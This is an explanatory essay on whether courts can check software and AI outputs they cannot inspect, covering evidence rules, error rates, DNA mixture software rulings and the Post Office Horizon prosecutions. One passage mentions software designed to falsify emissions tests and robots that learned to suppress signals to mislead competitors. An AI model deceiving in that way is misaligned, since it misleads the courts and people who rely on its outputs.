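# Can courts check the outputs of AI systems they cannot inspect?

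## What a court can examine and what it can order

Courts have taken evidence from machines for well over a century, starting with cameras and scientific instruments. American judges were ruling on blood tests and a breath tester called the Drunk-O-Meter by the 1940s, and on the output of business tabulating machines by the 1960s. *Machine Testimony* (2017), by the law professor Andrea Roth, traces this history. More of the reasoning now happens inside the device. Software estimates whose DNA is in a mixed sample and how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Such an output is opaque when the court cannot follow how the software reached it.

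*Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (Baker and Hobart, 2025), a chapter of the scientific manual for American federal judges, mentions several ways AI outputs come before judges: a party offers them as evidence, a tool advises the judge on bail or sentencing, or someone sues over what an AI product did. In each case, the judge has much the same difficulty deciding whether the result is any good and what to do if nobody in court can tell.

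### Why the court cannot see inside

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* distinguishes three sources of opacity that people tend to confuse. The first is secrecy, where a company or state agency withholds the workings of a system, usually as a trade secret. The second is technical illiteracy. The code may be public, but a judge cannot read it, and a single DNA program can run to 170,000 lines. The third is machine learning itself. A learned model applies a rule that nobody wrote down. Training on data sets a huge number of numerical weights, and even the engineers who ran the training cannot fully translate those weights into reasons. A blog essay on Burrell's work, *What's Happening Inside the Black Box* (2016), calls the three types intentional, illiterate and intrinsic opacity.

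The standard legal remedy, a protective order, works well only when the obstacle is secrecy. It lets the other side's experts see secret material and forbids them to spread it. If the obstacle is complexity, the order helps only partly, because it gives an expert access but does not find or pay for one. With a learned model, the order does little by itself, because an expert can have every weight in the model and still be unable to say why it produced a particular output about a particular person.

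An expert who cannot inspect a system can still test it. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, list seven things that developers have and their opponents usually lack: the model, the data, the documentation, the usage logs, expertise, computing power and the engineering tools to run an analysis. They argue that a party can often substitute one for another. Someone who cannot see a model's internals may learn much the same from the right to query it many times, enough computing power and a set of logs. This is plausible for questions such as whether a tool scores one group higher than another, but less so when the dispute is about a rare coding mistake that ordinary queries would never trigger.

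Sometimes a court decides that it does not need to examine the system. In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), an immigration case that Cen and colleagues discuss, the government described its Chinook software as a display that arranges an applicant's details for the officer. The applicant wanted the Chinook spreadsheets, the officer's working notes and a risk indicator. The department deleted the spreadsheets daily, and the court found the other two irrelevant because, in its view, a human had made the decision. This made it impossible to investigate whether the screen's layout had influenced the officer.

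### The powers, and what counts as a check

A judge who doubts an output has more choices than letting it in or keeping it out.

| Power | What the judge does | The usual obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude | Keeps the output out of evidence | Someone has to object, and the judge has to assess the method |
| Order disclosure | Makes a party hand over code, data, tests or logs | The party asking has to show why it needs them |
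| Hear or appoint experts | Takes evidence from the parties' specialists, or from one the court picks | Independent experts are scarce and costly |
| Give less weight | Admits the output but discounts it, or warns the jury | The court needs some idea of how wrong it may be |
| Override | Departs from a score or its attached recommendation | The judge's own estimate may be worse |
| Demand reasons | Makes whoever relied on the output explain the decision | With a learned model there may be no true explanation to give |
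| Award damages | Makes the maker or user pay for harm | The injured person has to prove fault and cause |

Much depends on which party has the burden of proof. A party offering expert evidence has to show that it is reliable, so in principle unresolved doubt about an AI output counts against the party relying on it. But a party asking for the code has to justify the request, often by pointing to a likely flaw, which it cannot do without the code. Cen and colleagues call this the "privatization of proof". They gathered cases to identify recurring arguments, so their work is better evidence of how this problem arises than of how often it does.

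"Check" can also mean different things. A court may catch an error in the case before it. It may make police forces and companies more careful because they expect questions, though this effect is hard to observe. Or it may drive a system out of use or force its makers to change it.

In a New Jersey dispute over the Alcotest 7110, a police breath tester, examining the source code contributed to changes in the software but did not get existing results excluded. Roth reports that a software expert read the code and counted 19,500 errors, nine of which might have affected a reading. A reviewing court declined to exclude the results, partly because the expert could not say with reasonable certainty that any of the errors had produced a false reading. The state's Supreme Court nevertheless cited the errors in 2008 when it ordered changes to the software.

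### Frye, Daubert and Rule 702

Exclusion depends on gatekeeping, the judge's decision whether technical evidence is reliable enough to be heard. American courts have two main tests for it.

The older test comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a federal appeals court refused to admit evidence from an early lie detector. Under Frye, the judge asks whether the method is generally accepted in its field. Some states, including New York and California, still use a version of this test. It appeals to courts because the judge doesn't need to understand the science, only to find out what scientists think of it. But it can be hard to decide whose acceptance counts, for example when geneticists accept a DNA program that no software engineer has examined. Roth argues that the engineers' views should count too.

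In the federal courts, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (1993) ended general acceptance as a precondition and gave the judge the job of assessing reliability directly. The opinion offered five factors:

- whether anyone can test the technique, or has tested it
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
- its known or potential rate of error
- whether standards and controls govern its use
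- whether the scientific community generally accepts it

The list is a guide, and no single factor is decisive. In *Kumho Tire* (1999), the Court extended the judge's duty to all expert testimony, scientific or otherwise.

*Rule 702* (2023) now sets the test for expert testimony. A qualified expert may testify if the side offering the testimony shows that, more likely than not, it will help the jury or judge, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. The rule makers added the "more likely than not" wording in 2023 because many courts had been treating the adequacy of an expert's data and the way the expert applied the method as questions of "weight" for the jury. The committee wrote in its notes that this was an incorrect application of the rule.

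Forensic science was part of the background to the 2023 change to Rule 702. In *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, Daniel Capra, the rules committee's reporter, recalls that Eric Lander, who co-chaired a presidential review of forensic testimony, asked whether the committee could "change a comma" as a pretext for a long note on reliability. Capra told him it could not, but the 2023 note does say that a judge deciding whether to admit forensic testimony should, where possible, receive an estimate of the method's error rate.

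According to the notes in the U.S. Code, a party that wants an expert's opinion admitted under Rule 702 has to show that it is reliable, which is a lower bar than showing it is correct. Two experts using competing methods can both meet that bar. If nobody objects, the judge need not make any finding of reliability, and according to the note from 2000, rejection of expert testimony had remained the exception after Daubert.

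Most of the five factors are hard to apply to opaque software. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (2026) notes that courts often do not know how good or representative a vendor's private test data were, that trade secrecy can restrict peer review, and that error rates change as a model drifts. Software also changes between versions. By some accounts that Baker and Hobart cite, Google adjusts its search algorithm 500 to 600 times a year, and a test of an earlier version of any such product is only indirect evidence about the current one. The 2026 paper concludes that a court cannot meaningfully assess an algorithm until someone reveals its design, data and validation, which seems too strong. Roth, who is critical of secret code, opposes a blanket rule of exclusion and gives Google Earth as an example of a complex and opaque system that can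 still supply accurate and useful evidence.

Roth worries that judges rely on validation studies, which test a system on cases with known answers, as proof of reliability. Laboratories often run those studies under tidy conditions, while police send the software degraded and ambiguous samples. There is also a problem when a party offers a machine's output without an expert. Rule 702 governs witnesses, and courts treat a machine as the method of the human expert who presents it, so the rule does not strictly apply in that case. The proposed Rule 707 would fill this gap.

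### What an error rate measures

A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend or to miss court, and it has several "rates of error." Suppose a tool scores ten defendants on a scale of 1 to 10. The four who later reoffend had scores of 9, 7, 6 and 3, and the six who do not had scores of 8, 5, 4, 2, 2 and 1.

If the court treats scores of 6 and above as high risk, it flags four people. One of them, who scored 8, never reoffends. That is one false positive among the six people who don't reoffend, or about 17%. The person who scored 3 does reoffend, which is one false negative among the four who do, or 25%. If the court lowers the cut-off to 3, it flags all four reoffenders but also wrongly flags three of the other six people. Where to set the cut-off depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which statistics cannot determine.

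Researchers often summarise a tool with the AUC ("area under the curve"), a figure that doesn't depend on a choice of cut-off. The curve plots the share of reoffenders the tool rightly flags against the share of non-reoffenders it wrongly flags, at every possible cut-off. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, with ties counting half. The ten defendants make 24 such pairs (four times six). The reoffender scores higher in 19 of them, so the AUC is 19/24, or about 0.79. Coin-tossing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

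AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk. A tool could put everyone in the right order and still state a 60% risk for a group in which 30% reoffend. AUC does not detect this error, which statisticians call poor calibration. It also does not show how many of the flagged people will reoffend, which depends on how common reoffending is. For example, if 100 of 1,000 defendants will reoffend, a tool with the error rates from the first cut-off catches 75 of them and wrongly flags 150 others, so two out of three people marked "high risk" would not have reoffended.

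### Cross-examining a machine

Under Daubert, the trial is meant to expose weaknesses in admitted evidence, mainly through "vigorous cross-examination". Lawyers developed both cross-examination and the rule against hearsay for people. The hearsay rule generally bars a statement made outside court if a party offers it to prove that what it asserts is true. The reasoning is that a witness may lie, speak ambiguously, misremember or misperceive, and that an oath and hostile questions in front of the jury help to reveal this.

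The hearsay rule fits machines poorly, as the case of Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado shows. Prosecutors charged him with illegally re-entering the United States, and he said that officers had arrested him on the Mexican side of the border. An officer had recorded GPS coordinates at the scene, and at trial the prosecution showed a Google Earth map with a digital tack at those coordinates, north of the border. Lizarraga-Tirado objected that the tack was hearsay. In 2015 a federal appeals court agreed that the tack was a clear assertion and said that one placed by hand would have been classic hearsay, but it held that the rule does not cover assertions by a machine. The court thought the authentication rules were sufficient. Roth objects that authentication establishes that an item is what its sponsor claims, here a Google Earth image, but leaves open whether the image is accurate.

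Roth describes "black box dangers" that can mislead a jury much as a witness's lies or failures of memory can, even though machines do not forget or feel tempted to lie. Designers can program a machine to give false results, as Volkswagen engineers did with software that misreported diesel emissions in tests. A learning system can also come to mislead without being designed to. In one experiment, robots competing for food began suppressing signals that would have led other robots to it. An output can be ambiguous, as when a thermometer reading taken in front of an air vent is offered as the temperature of the room. The analysis may also be wrong because of a coding error, a bad assumption or training data unlike the case at hand.

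Defendants have argued that courts should treat the programmer as the real witness, which would exclude the output unless the programmer testified. Courts have mostly refused, and Roth thinks they are right. The technicians who ran a blood sample through a gas chromatograph had only the printout and could not independently confirm or deny that the sample contained drugs. The designer of a machine-learning system may not even be able to predict its output. Putting a human expert on the stand can thus give an impression of scrutiny without anyone examining the source of the claim.

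In American criminal trials, the Sixth Amendment's Confrontation Clause also gives the accused the right to face "the witnesses against him". In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not use a drug chemist's affidavit vouching for a machine result unless the chemist testified. The evidence scholars Cheng and Nunn see little value in such live testimony when a standardised process produced the result. A reply, *Beyond Cross-Examination*, supports their call to let opponents scrutinise the process directly but rejects the idea that courtroom safeguards are then a waste of time. Most scholars who have considered whether the machine itself could be the "witness" have said no. Roth says that it sometimes could, and would read the clause as a right to meaningful impeachment, meaning a fair chance to attack the source's credibility. Welton (2024)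 responds to judges who call that impossible or impractical by working out which forms of confrontation would suit which kinds of machine.

Roth's own suggestions are mostly practical. The defence could run the program before trial using its own assumptions, much as a lawyer puts hypotheticals to an expert. The prosecution would have to disclose earlier runs on the same sample, and a second program would have to confirm the first one's result before a conviction could rest on it. In a later essay, *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, Roth still found that the federal rules gave litigants too few ways to test evidence whose flaws cross-examination cannot expose.

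When Roth wrote in 2017, American states had already gone further mainly in breath testing. California, for instance, requires the operator to watch the driver for fifteen minutes before the test, because a belch can leave alcohol in the mouth and inflate the reading. But even there, the jury still hears the result if the operator skips a step, and the omission generally affects only how much weight the result deserves.

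## DNA mixture software: admission with and without the source code

Probabilistic genotyping software estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. Crime laboratories use it when several people have left DNA on the same gun or glove and an analyst cannot separate their profiles by eye. The two programs that appear repeatedly in American courts are STRmix, developed by government scientists in New Zealand and Australia, and TrueAllele, from the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics. Some judges have let defence experts read the source code and others have refused, so the cases allow a rough comparison of what each approach reveals.

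### From a swab to a likelihood ratio

Before the software is used, analysts extract DNA from the swab and make millions of copies of short stretches at fixed places, called loci. At each locus a person has two variants, or alleles, one from each parent, and alleles differ in length. A machine sorts the copied fragments by length and draws a chart of peaks. The position of a peak shows which allele is present, and its height roughly indicates how much of it there was. One person normally leaves at most two peaks at a locus, so three or more suggest a mixture.

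The chart does not show which peak came from whom. Two contributors may share an allele. Copying also creates small false peaks beside the real ones, known as stutter. In a faint sample, a real allele may fail to appear ("drop-out") or a stray fragment may add one ("drop-in"). Lemieux (2025), in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, a trial judge's very long ruling on STRmix, describes how the program handles this:

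1. The analyst enters the peaks and an estimate of how many people contributed.
2. The program proposes a set of genotypes (pairs of alleles) for the contributors, with proportions of DNA and levels of degradation, and calculates how well the proposal explains the peaks.
3. It changes the proposal slightly, keeps or rejects the change, and repeats this many thousands of times. Eight of these random walks run at once, and the program ignores the early part of each.
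4. It tallies the genotypes it kept and gives each possible set a weight between 0 and 1.
5. It uses the weights, the suspect's genotype and the frequency of each allele in the population to calculate a likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the suspect contributed than if an unrelated stranger did. Suppose, in a made-up case with one locus, that the main contributor's alleles are clear, and the program gives the second contributor a weight of 0.7 for alleles 12 and 14, 0.2 for two copies of 14, and 0.1 for two copies of 12. The suspect has 12 and 14. In the population, 4% of people have that pair, 4% have two 14s and 1% have two 12s. If the suspect was the second contributor, the weight is 0.7. If a stranger was, the weight is the average over everyone the stranger might be, which is (0.7 × 0.04) + (0.2 × 0.04) + (0.1 × 0.01), or 0.037.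 The ratio is 0.7 divided by 0.037, about 19.

Ratios from separate loci multiply, so ten loci like this one would give about 6 trillion. Multiplying them also compounds any difference in modelling. If another program gave more weight to two 14s for the same peaks, with weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the ratio at this locus would be only 2.7, and ten such loci would give about 21,000.

A ratio above 1 supports the claim that the suspect contributed, and one below 1 counts against it. To get the odds that the suspect contributed, you multiply the ratio by the prior odds, meaning the odds based on all the other evidence. If the police have no other evidence, and about a million other people in the city could equally have left the DNA, the prior odds are 1 to 1,000,000. A ratio of 10,000 then gives odds of only 1 to 100 (10,000 × 1/1,000,000), or a chance of about 1%. If other evidence had already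 put the odds at 1 to 10, the same ratio would raise them to 1,000 to 1.

Judges also misdescribe the likelihood ratio. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division described it as comparing the probability that the defendant contributed with the probability that someone else did. That comparison already includes the prior odds. Lemieux quoted this description near the start of the Caneiro ruling and described the ratio correctly some pages later. A jury cannot learn how or when the DNA got there, even from a correct ratio.

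### What earlier code reviews found

New Jersey already had a precedent for making companies disclose secret code. In *State v. Chun* (2008), a breath-test case, the state's Supreme Court had ordered the manufacturer, Draeger, to hand over its software for independent review. Reviewers found thousands of errors, which led to changes in the program, but the courts did not throw out all the existing results.

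New York City's experience gives the best argument for examining the source code of DNA software. The city medical examiner's office built its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and used it in thousands of prosecutions. The office resisted disclosing the code until a federal judge refused to quash a subpoena for it. Nathan Adams, a systems engineer working for the defence, then found that the program dropped a locus from the calculation, without alerting the user, when the frequencies of certain alleles added up to more than 0.97. Neither the published papers on FST nor the validation materials mentioned this rule, and it may have been added after a validation study. Experts who briefed the court in Pickett said the rule tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt. After the code was disclosed, the office announced that it would phase out FST.

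The program had been through several validation studies, but a study cannot test a change made after it. People reviewing the published method also had no reason to look for a rule that the publications left out.

STRmix is a weaker example. In 2015, authorities in Queensland, Australia, confirmed that a coding error had affected DNA evidence in criminal cases. Two software experts told the New Jersey Appellate Division that the error affected sixty cases and twenty-four needed new likelihood ratios, but according to a newspaper report the court cited, the old and new ratios appeared to be the same. Early in its opinion, the court wrote that analysts found the STRmix errors after the developers had to reveal the code, but it later accepted the prosecution's point that testing had found them first. Within two weeks, the developers published a rebuttal in which they complained that several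 of the outside briefs contained incorrect information (STRmix, 2021).

John Buckleton, one of STRmix's creators, later testified in Caneiro that users had found every known coding error and that code review had found none. Steven Myers, a criminalist at the California Department of Justice, found three of them by redoing the program's calculations in Excel. Adams had stated under oath in Pickett that reading the STRmix code in 2015 showed him problems he could not have learned about any other way, but confidentiality agreements limited what he could say about them in later cases.

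### Pickett: access under a protective order

Corey Pickett's case began with a shooting in Jersey City in April 2017 that killed one person and wounded a ten-year-old girl. Police retracing Pickett's path found a revolver and a ski mask. Ordinary DNA analysis tied Pickett to the mask, but the samples from the gun were too poor for that method. The state sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose TrueAllele software linked Pickett to the revolver too.

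The defence asked for the source code before cross-examining Mark Perlin, the company's co-founder and the prosecution's expert. Perlin said that the code was a trade secret and that at least ten other groups had developed similar software. The company offered to let a defence expert read the code on a stand-alone computer, under supervision and video recording. The expert could take only handwritten notes and would automatically owe $1 million for any breach of these terms. Perlin estimated that reading all 170,000 lines, at ten lines an hour, would take about eight and a half years. He meant this to show that the request was unreasonable, but the judges took it as evidence that the inspection on offer was useless.

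The judges ordered access to the code, bug reports, change logs and design documents under a protective order. They wrote that intellectual property law exists to stop competitors from stealing secrets and was "never meant to justify concealing relevant information" from parties to a criminal case. They pointed out that civil courts often order companies to disclose code. A model order for patent cases in Northern California imposes no automatic fine, though far more money may be at stake in those cases.

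Under the decision, a defendant must show a "particularized need" to get the code. The judge considers whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how the court can protect the code's owner, and anything unusual about the case. Pickett met this test with a detailed declaration from Adams, which gave a general account of how such programs fail and examples from similar ones. Accepting this kind of evidence partly solves the problem that a defendant cannot point to a flaw in code he has not been allowed to read.

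By then there were thirty-six validation studies of TrueAllele. Seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin was an author of six of those. None examined whether the code correctly carried out the published method. Upturn, a technology policy group, added that the version used on Pickett's samples came out after every study.

The prosecutors asked the court to reconsider less than two weeks later. According to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021), they argued that the court had relied on incorrect information. They also took their objections to the state's Supreme Court. The Appellate Division had left the trial judge to decide whether TrueAllele was reliable, at a resumed hearing after the defence had seen the code. A case about the rival program shows more fully what a defence team does with such access.

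### Caneiro: twelve days on STRmix

Paul Caneiro was charged with murdering four relatives, who died in Colts Neck, New Jersey, in November 2018. A private laboratory, Bode Technology, used STRmix on thirteen items. The State said in its brief that analysts from a single county laboratory had already testified about STRmix results some 33 times, and that no New Jersey court had held a Frye or Daubert hearing on the software.

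Judge Lemieux held an admissibility hearing over twelve days in late 2024, with seven prosecution experts, five defence experts and more than 180 exhibits. By then, the state's Supreme Court had replaced the Frye test in criminal cases with one close to Daubert. Lemieux admitted the evidence in March 2025.

The defence had been able to read the code of both versions at issue and conceded that it had found no bugs. This concession is limited evidence for the software because nobody had reviewed the code thoroughly. Adams had three days with the first version and could not get it to run. The judge blamed him for not asking the developers for help. Paul Martin, a computer scientist, looked at both versions and thought the code "quite good", but testified that he had only "surfed across" most of it and was not looking for errors. A complete review would have taken far longer than either expert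 spent.

The defence's larger argument was that STRmix should have been developed to meet IEEE 1012, an engineering standard that, for the most critical systems, calls for checking by people who are technically, managerially and financially independent of the developers. Lemieux found that the standard was voluntary for this kind of program. The defence compared STRmix to safety-critical systems such as aircraft controls, and the judge replied that a failed brake causes a crash at once, while a wrong DNA result still has to get past cross-examination and a jury. That is true, but jurors cannot notice a wrong weight at one locus, so the safeguard depends on an expert finding the mistake first.

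Danielle Reed, the Bode analyst, had excluded one of the family members from a sample. In the courtroom, a defence lawyer ran STRmix with that person entered as a possible contributor, and the program returned a ratio of 9,730 in favour of inclusion. Reed explained that the laboratory's old rules had allowed her to exclude people on grounds it no longer used, and that she would not have excluded the relative under the new rules. Lemieux thought this did not damage her credibility. Still, the demonstration exposed a questionable human decision that reading the source code would not have revealed, and it required only a licensed copy of the program and a lawyer trained to use it.

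### Anderson: admission without the code

A year later, in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (Bove, 2026), the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, admitted TrueAllele results although the defence had not received the code. Police had found a gun in a bag with Anderson's identity document. The state laboratory found DNA from several people on the gun but could not determine whether any of it was Anderson's. TrueAllele calculated a ratio of 11.5 trillion.

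The prosecution gave the defence the algorithm, a log of changes to the code, testing materials, and the use of a computer running TrueAllele with about 27,000 other DNA profiles. Cybergenetics had also run five unaffiliated programs on the same data, and all gave similar ratios. The court found this sufficient because the question under Daubert was whether the defence could test the method, and it could do so without the source code. The judges added that "Daubert is not a criminal discovery device" and declined to authorise a "fishing expedition".

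The error rates came from the company's founder, who testified for the prosecution. He cited 42 validation studies. Eight were peer-reviewed, and he had co-written seven of those. One of them, a 2014 study with Virginia's forensic science department, reported a false-positive rate of 0.005%, or one in 20,000. He estimated the rate for human analysts at 2% to 6%. For a ratio as large as the one in this case, he put the chance of error at about one in 146 trillion.

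These figures measure different things. The Virginia rate came from a study of casework, in which researchers counted how often the program linked people to samples they had no connection with. The rate of one in 146 trillion must come mostly from the statistical model, because nobody can run enough comparisons to observe it. It estimates how often a stranger's DNA would match this well by chance and doesn't account for a swapped sample, a wrong setting or a bug, any of which is far more likely than one in 146 trillion.

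The defence's expert said that software averages six errors per thousand lines, which would mean about a thousand errors in a program of 170,000 lines. But most errors in any program never change the answer, and the court wanted to hear about one that might. The court was less patient because the same expert had already read TrueAllele's code, under a protective order, in an earlier Pennsylvania case, *United States v. Ellis*, which ended in a guilty plea. He pointed to no specific fault from that review, and Bove noted that the defence had never asked for relief from the Ellis order to let him do so.

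That is a fair criticism of the defence, but it also shows a drawback of protective orders, the standard remedy. An order lets one defendant's expert examine the source code, but it can stop the next defendant from learning what the expert saw. Each review then starts from scratch, in a case that may well end in a plea.

The two courts also disagreed about whose acceptance counts. The Appellate Division in Pickett counted computer science among TrueAllele's fields and said that acceptance by DNA scientists alone might be too narrow a test. The court in Bove limited the field to forensic DNA identification, partly because nearly all science now uses software and the defence's argument had no obvious limit.

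The court in Anderson left any remaining flaws to cross-examination at trial. But Anderson had pleaded guilty while keeping the right to appeal the DNA ruling, so there was no trial where a jury could hear the software challenged.

### Is testing enough?

Prosecutors and vendors say that testing finds faults better than reading the code does, and the record on STRmix supports them. The guidelines that most American DNA laboratories follow call for tests on known samples and do not require anyone to read the code. In 2016, a commission of the International Society for Forensic Genetics wrote that it did not consider examining source code useful for finding facts in court, although it thought the code should be available if a court asked for it.

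Tests also produce an error rate, which reading code does not. Lemieux cited a study in which programs supported including 1.35% of people who had not contributed to the mixture and excluded 2.07% of those who had. In the FBI's study of STRmix, the figures were 0.1% and 6.1%. The prosecution's experts objected to calling all of these errors, because some non-contributors share many alleles with a mixture and a correct program should give them a likelihood ratio somewhat above 1.

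One of the New Jersey Appellate Division's main arguments in Pickett was that a breath test can be checked against a blood sample, while a likelihood ratio has no true value to check it against, so reading the code is the closest substitute. That is right about any single ratio, but a large set of them can be checked. If the ratios are accurate, their average among people who did not contribute must be 1, so no more than one non-contributor in 10,000 can get a ratio of 10,000 or more. Michael Coble, a prosecution expert in Caneiro, gave a version of this rule as the most concise available statement of the error rate. Researchers can run thousands of known non-contributors through the program and count how many get high ratios. If too many do, the program overstates the evidence, even if its code appears sound.

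The check has limits. Buckleton testified that STRmix had been through 9 billion comparisons with false donors, but these can directly confirm ratios only up to the billions, and juries hear figures in the trillions and beyond. The test samples also have to resemble the evidence. Lemieux was impressed that STRmix and manual analysis agreed on a pair of jeans from Caneiro's home, but manual analysis works only on fairly clear samples, for which the software is least needed.

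Different programs can give conflicting results for faint mixtures. *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (2023), by William Thompson, a criminologist at the University of California, Irvine, describes a federal criminal case in which STRmix and TrueAllele analysed the same item. STRmix produced a ratio of 24 in favour of the suspect not being a contributor. TrueAllele produced ratios ranging from 1.2 million to 16.7 million in favour of the suspect being a contributor, depending on the reference population. Thompson traced the gap locus by locus to differences in modelling, in the thresholds for counting a peak and in the estimated proportions of the mixture, and to an ad hoc procedure that TrueAllele used at some loci.

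Both programs could have produced this while running exactly as their designers intended, so a reviewer checking the code against the specification might have found nothing. Comparing the programs on the same sample revealed the problem. In Anderson, six programs roughly agreed, and the same kind of comparison gave real support to the result, although the company that sells one of the programs ran the comparison.

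Code review is still better at finding some faults. A program can give correct results on every test sample and still fail on an input that triggers a rarely used line of code. It can also depart from its published method in ways nobody thinks to test, as FST did. A sensible court would want both code review and testing. If it could have only one, the evidence so far favours independent testing on samples like the one in the case, with the defence given access to a working copy. Independence is important because, by Lemieux's count, the three main STRmix developers had written or co-written 95 of the roughly 120 articles about the program, and seventeen involved none of its principal architects.

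### Why judges have excluded results

Courts rarely exclude results from DNA mixture software, and when they do, the laboratory's own practice has tended to matter more than the code. Prosecutors accused Oral Hillary of murdering a twelve-year-old boy in Potsdam, New York, and turned to STRmix after TrueAllele gave an inconclusive result on the DNA. In 2016 the judge excluded the STRmix result because the state police laboratory that had processed the sample had not done its own validation of the program. He later acquitted Hillary.

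A federal judge in New York excluded DNA evidence on similar grounds in March 2025. Six biological relatives had used the comforter that the laboratory tested, and relatives share many alleles, which makes a mixture much harder to separate. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers' case page, *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston*, reports that the judge found gaps in the laboratory's capabilities, and that the government had not given the laboratory the facts it needed. The judge also thought the evidence was irrelevant because nobody disputed that the defendant's DNA would be on his own comforter.

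Both judges asked whether this laboratory had shown that it could handle this kind of sample, a question they could answer without understanding 170,000 lines of code. A broader challenge to the software failed on appeal in *United States v. Gissantaner*. A Michigan judge excluded STRmix evidence in 2019, partly for lack of independent review, but a federal appeals court reversed the decision in 2021. In *United States v. Russell* (2024), however, the Ninth Circuit faulted a trial judge for admitting STRmix evidence without a hearing, though its ruling is non-precedential.

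### Relying on earlier rulings

In *Pickett*, the New Jersey Appellate Division worried that courts were accepting TrueAllele largely because other courts had. The judges said that repetition does not make a scientific claim reliable, even though it can settle a legal rule. Eighteen courts had refused to order independent review of the software's code. The judges traced these decisions to a 2012 Pennsylvania case, *Commonwealth v. Foley*, which relied on two peer-reviewed studies without mentioning that Mark Perlin, TrueAllele's creator, was an author of both. Later courts cited *Foley* without looking further, and the result was an authority "house of cards".

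Cybergenetics' *Appellate Decisions* (2026) reports that judges have admitted TrueAllele after a challenge more than fifty times, and that appellate courts ruled in its favor in all nine appeals. These are the company's own figures, and readers can learn little from the number of admissions without knowing how many of those judges heard from an independent expert.

The judge in Lemieux rejected the comparison with a house of cards, writing that Pickett was about access to the code and that most of the decisions it criticised were unpublished or had no value as precedent. The judge did treat other courts' rulings as support for STRmix, but after hearing twelve experts. The court in Bove could also rely on a two-day hearing. The worry in Pickett applies less to these two cases than to the roughly 33 occasions on which New Jersey juries and judges received STRmix results without any such hearing.

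The New Jersey Supreme Court has now taken up the same problem with a much older technique, fingerprint comparison. Rabner (2026) wrote for a unanimous court in *State v. French G. Lee*, in which Lee had been convicted of burgling a restaurant twice. Lee had challenged the fingerprint evidence before trial, citing two national reports that raised questions about the method, and the trial judge had refused to hold a hearing. Lee's *Supplemental Respondent Brief* (2025) argued that no New Jersey court had ever examined whether fingerprint comparison is reliable. The prosecution replied in the *State's Combined Response to Amicus Briefs* (State of New Jersey, 2026) that the agreement of courts across the country "speaks volumes" and that a hearing would be a costly way to re-establish what everyone knew.

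The court granted Lee the hearing but left the conviction in place for now. According to Ankney's *New Jersey Supreme Court Orders Plenary Hearing Before Special Adjudicator*, the decision means that a judge facing a substantive challenge has to assess the evidence and cannot rely on a century of judicial acceptance. The court recalled a retired appellate judge, Carmen Messano, to hold the hearing, with an appointment running from September 2026 to March 2027 (New Jersey Supreme Court, 2026).

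Lee bears on the DNA cases because Bove's opinion in Anderson repeatedly relies on *United States v. Mitchell*, a 2004 decision in which the Third Circuit found fingerprint identification reliable. The opinion cites Mitchell for the points that analysts may use some discretion, that studies written by interested parties can count, and that the relevant scientific community is the forensic one. Messano's findings will not bind a federal court, but if they go against fingerprint identification, defence lawyers will have a new reason to ask why a fingerprint case should set the standard for software.

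## The Post Office Horizon prosecutions: presuming that a computer works

In American federal courts, a party offering expert evidence has to show that it is reliable. Criminal courts in England and Wales instead presume that a computer was working properly and leave the other side to produce evidence that it was not. For more than a decade, the Post Office relied on figures from its accounting system, Horizon, to prosecute the people who ran its branches. Horizon was conventional software without AI. Its engineers traced and recorded many of its errors, but defendants did not get to see those records.

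### How a shortfall became a crime

Many British post offices are small branches inside a shop, run by a sub-postmaster. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021), the Post Office rolled out Horizon, a computer system now run by Fujitsu, in 2000. Horizon recorded every transaction at the counter and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. At the end of each trading period, the sub-postmaster had to declare the accounts complete before the branch could start the next one.

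Suppose Horizon calculated that a branch should have £12,000 and the sub-postmaster counted £10,000. A thief might have taken £2,000, a clerk might have handed out too much change, or Horizon might have recorded one payment twice. The screen would show the same shortfall in all three cases.

Sub-postmasters had no way to dispute a figure within Horizon. They could ring a helpline, but the Post Office treated a challenged shortfall as an undisputed debt and led them to believe that they had to pay whatever the cause. Some used their own savings or borrowed. Others could not pay and, to keep the branch trading, signed off accounts they knew to be wrong, which is the crime of false accounting. Most of the prosecutions in the appeal began when auditors found a shortfall. The Post Office was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor in these cases. It also had a contractual right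 to any information about Horizon that Fujitsu held.

The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) gives the number of wrongly convicted sub-postmasters only as "hundreds". The barrister Paul Marshall wrote in *English law's evidential presumption that computer systems are reliable* (2020) that about 900 convictions were open to review.

### What the presumption asks of a defendant

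English law used to be stricter. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a party could use a computer-produced document as evidence only after showing that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking improper use had made it inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document's contents.

In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing section 69 without replacing it. It accepted the view that most computer errors are either obvious at once or come from mistakes in data entry. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and from 2000 the courts applied a common-law presumption that "mechanical instruments" were in order at the relevant time. The commission had made clear that this phrase included computers, as IALS's *Recommendations for the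 probity of computer evidence* (2020) points out.

The presumption is rebuttable. According to the Ministry of Justice, the defence only has to show that the software *may* not have been working correctly, and the prosecution must then prove that it was. In principle, the defence does not have to find the bug or show that it caused the loss.

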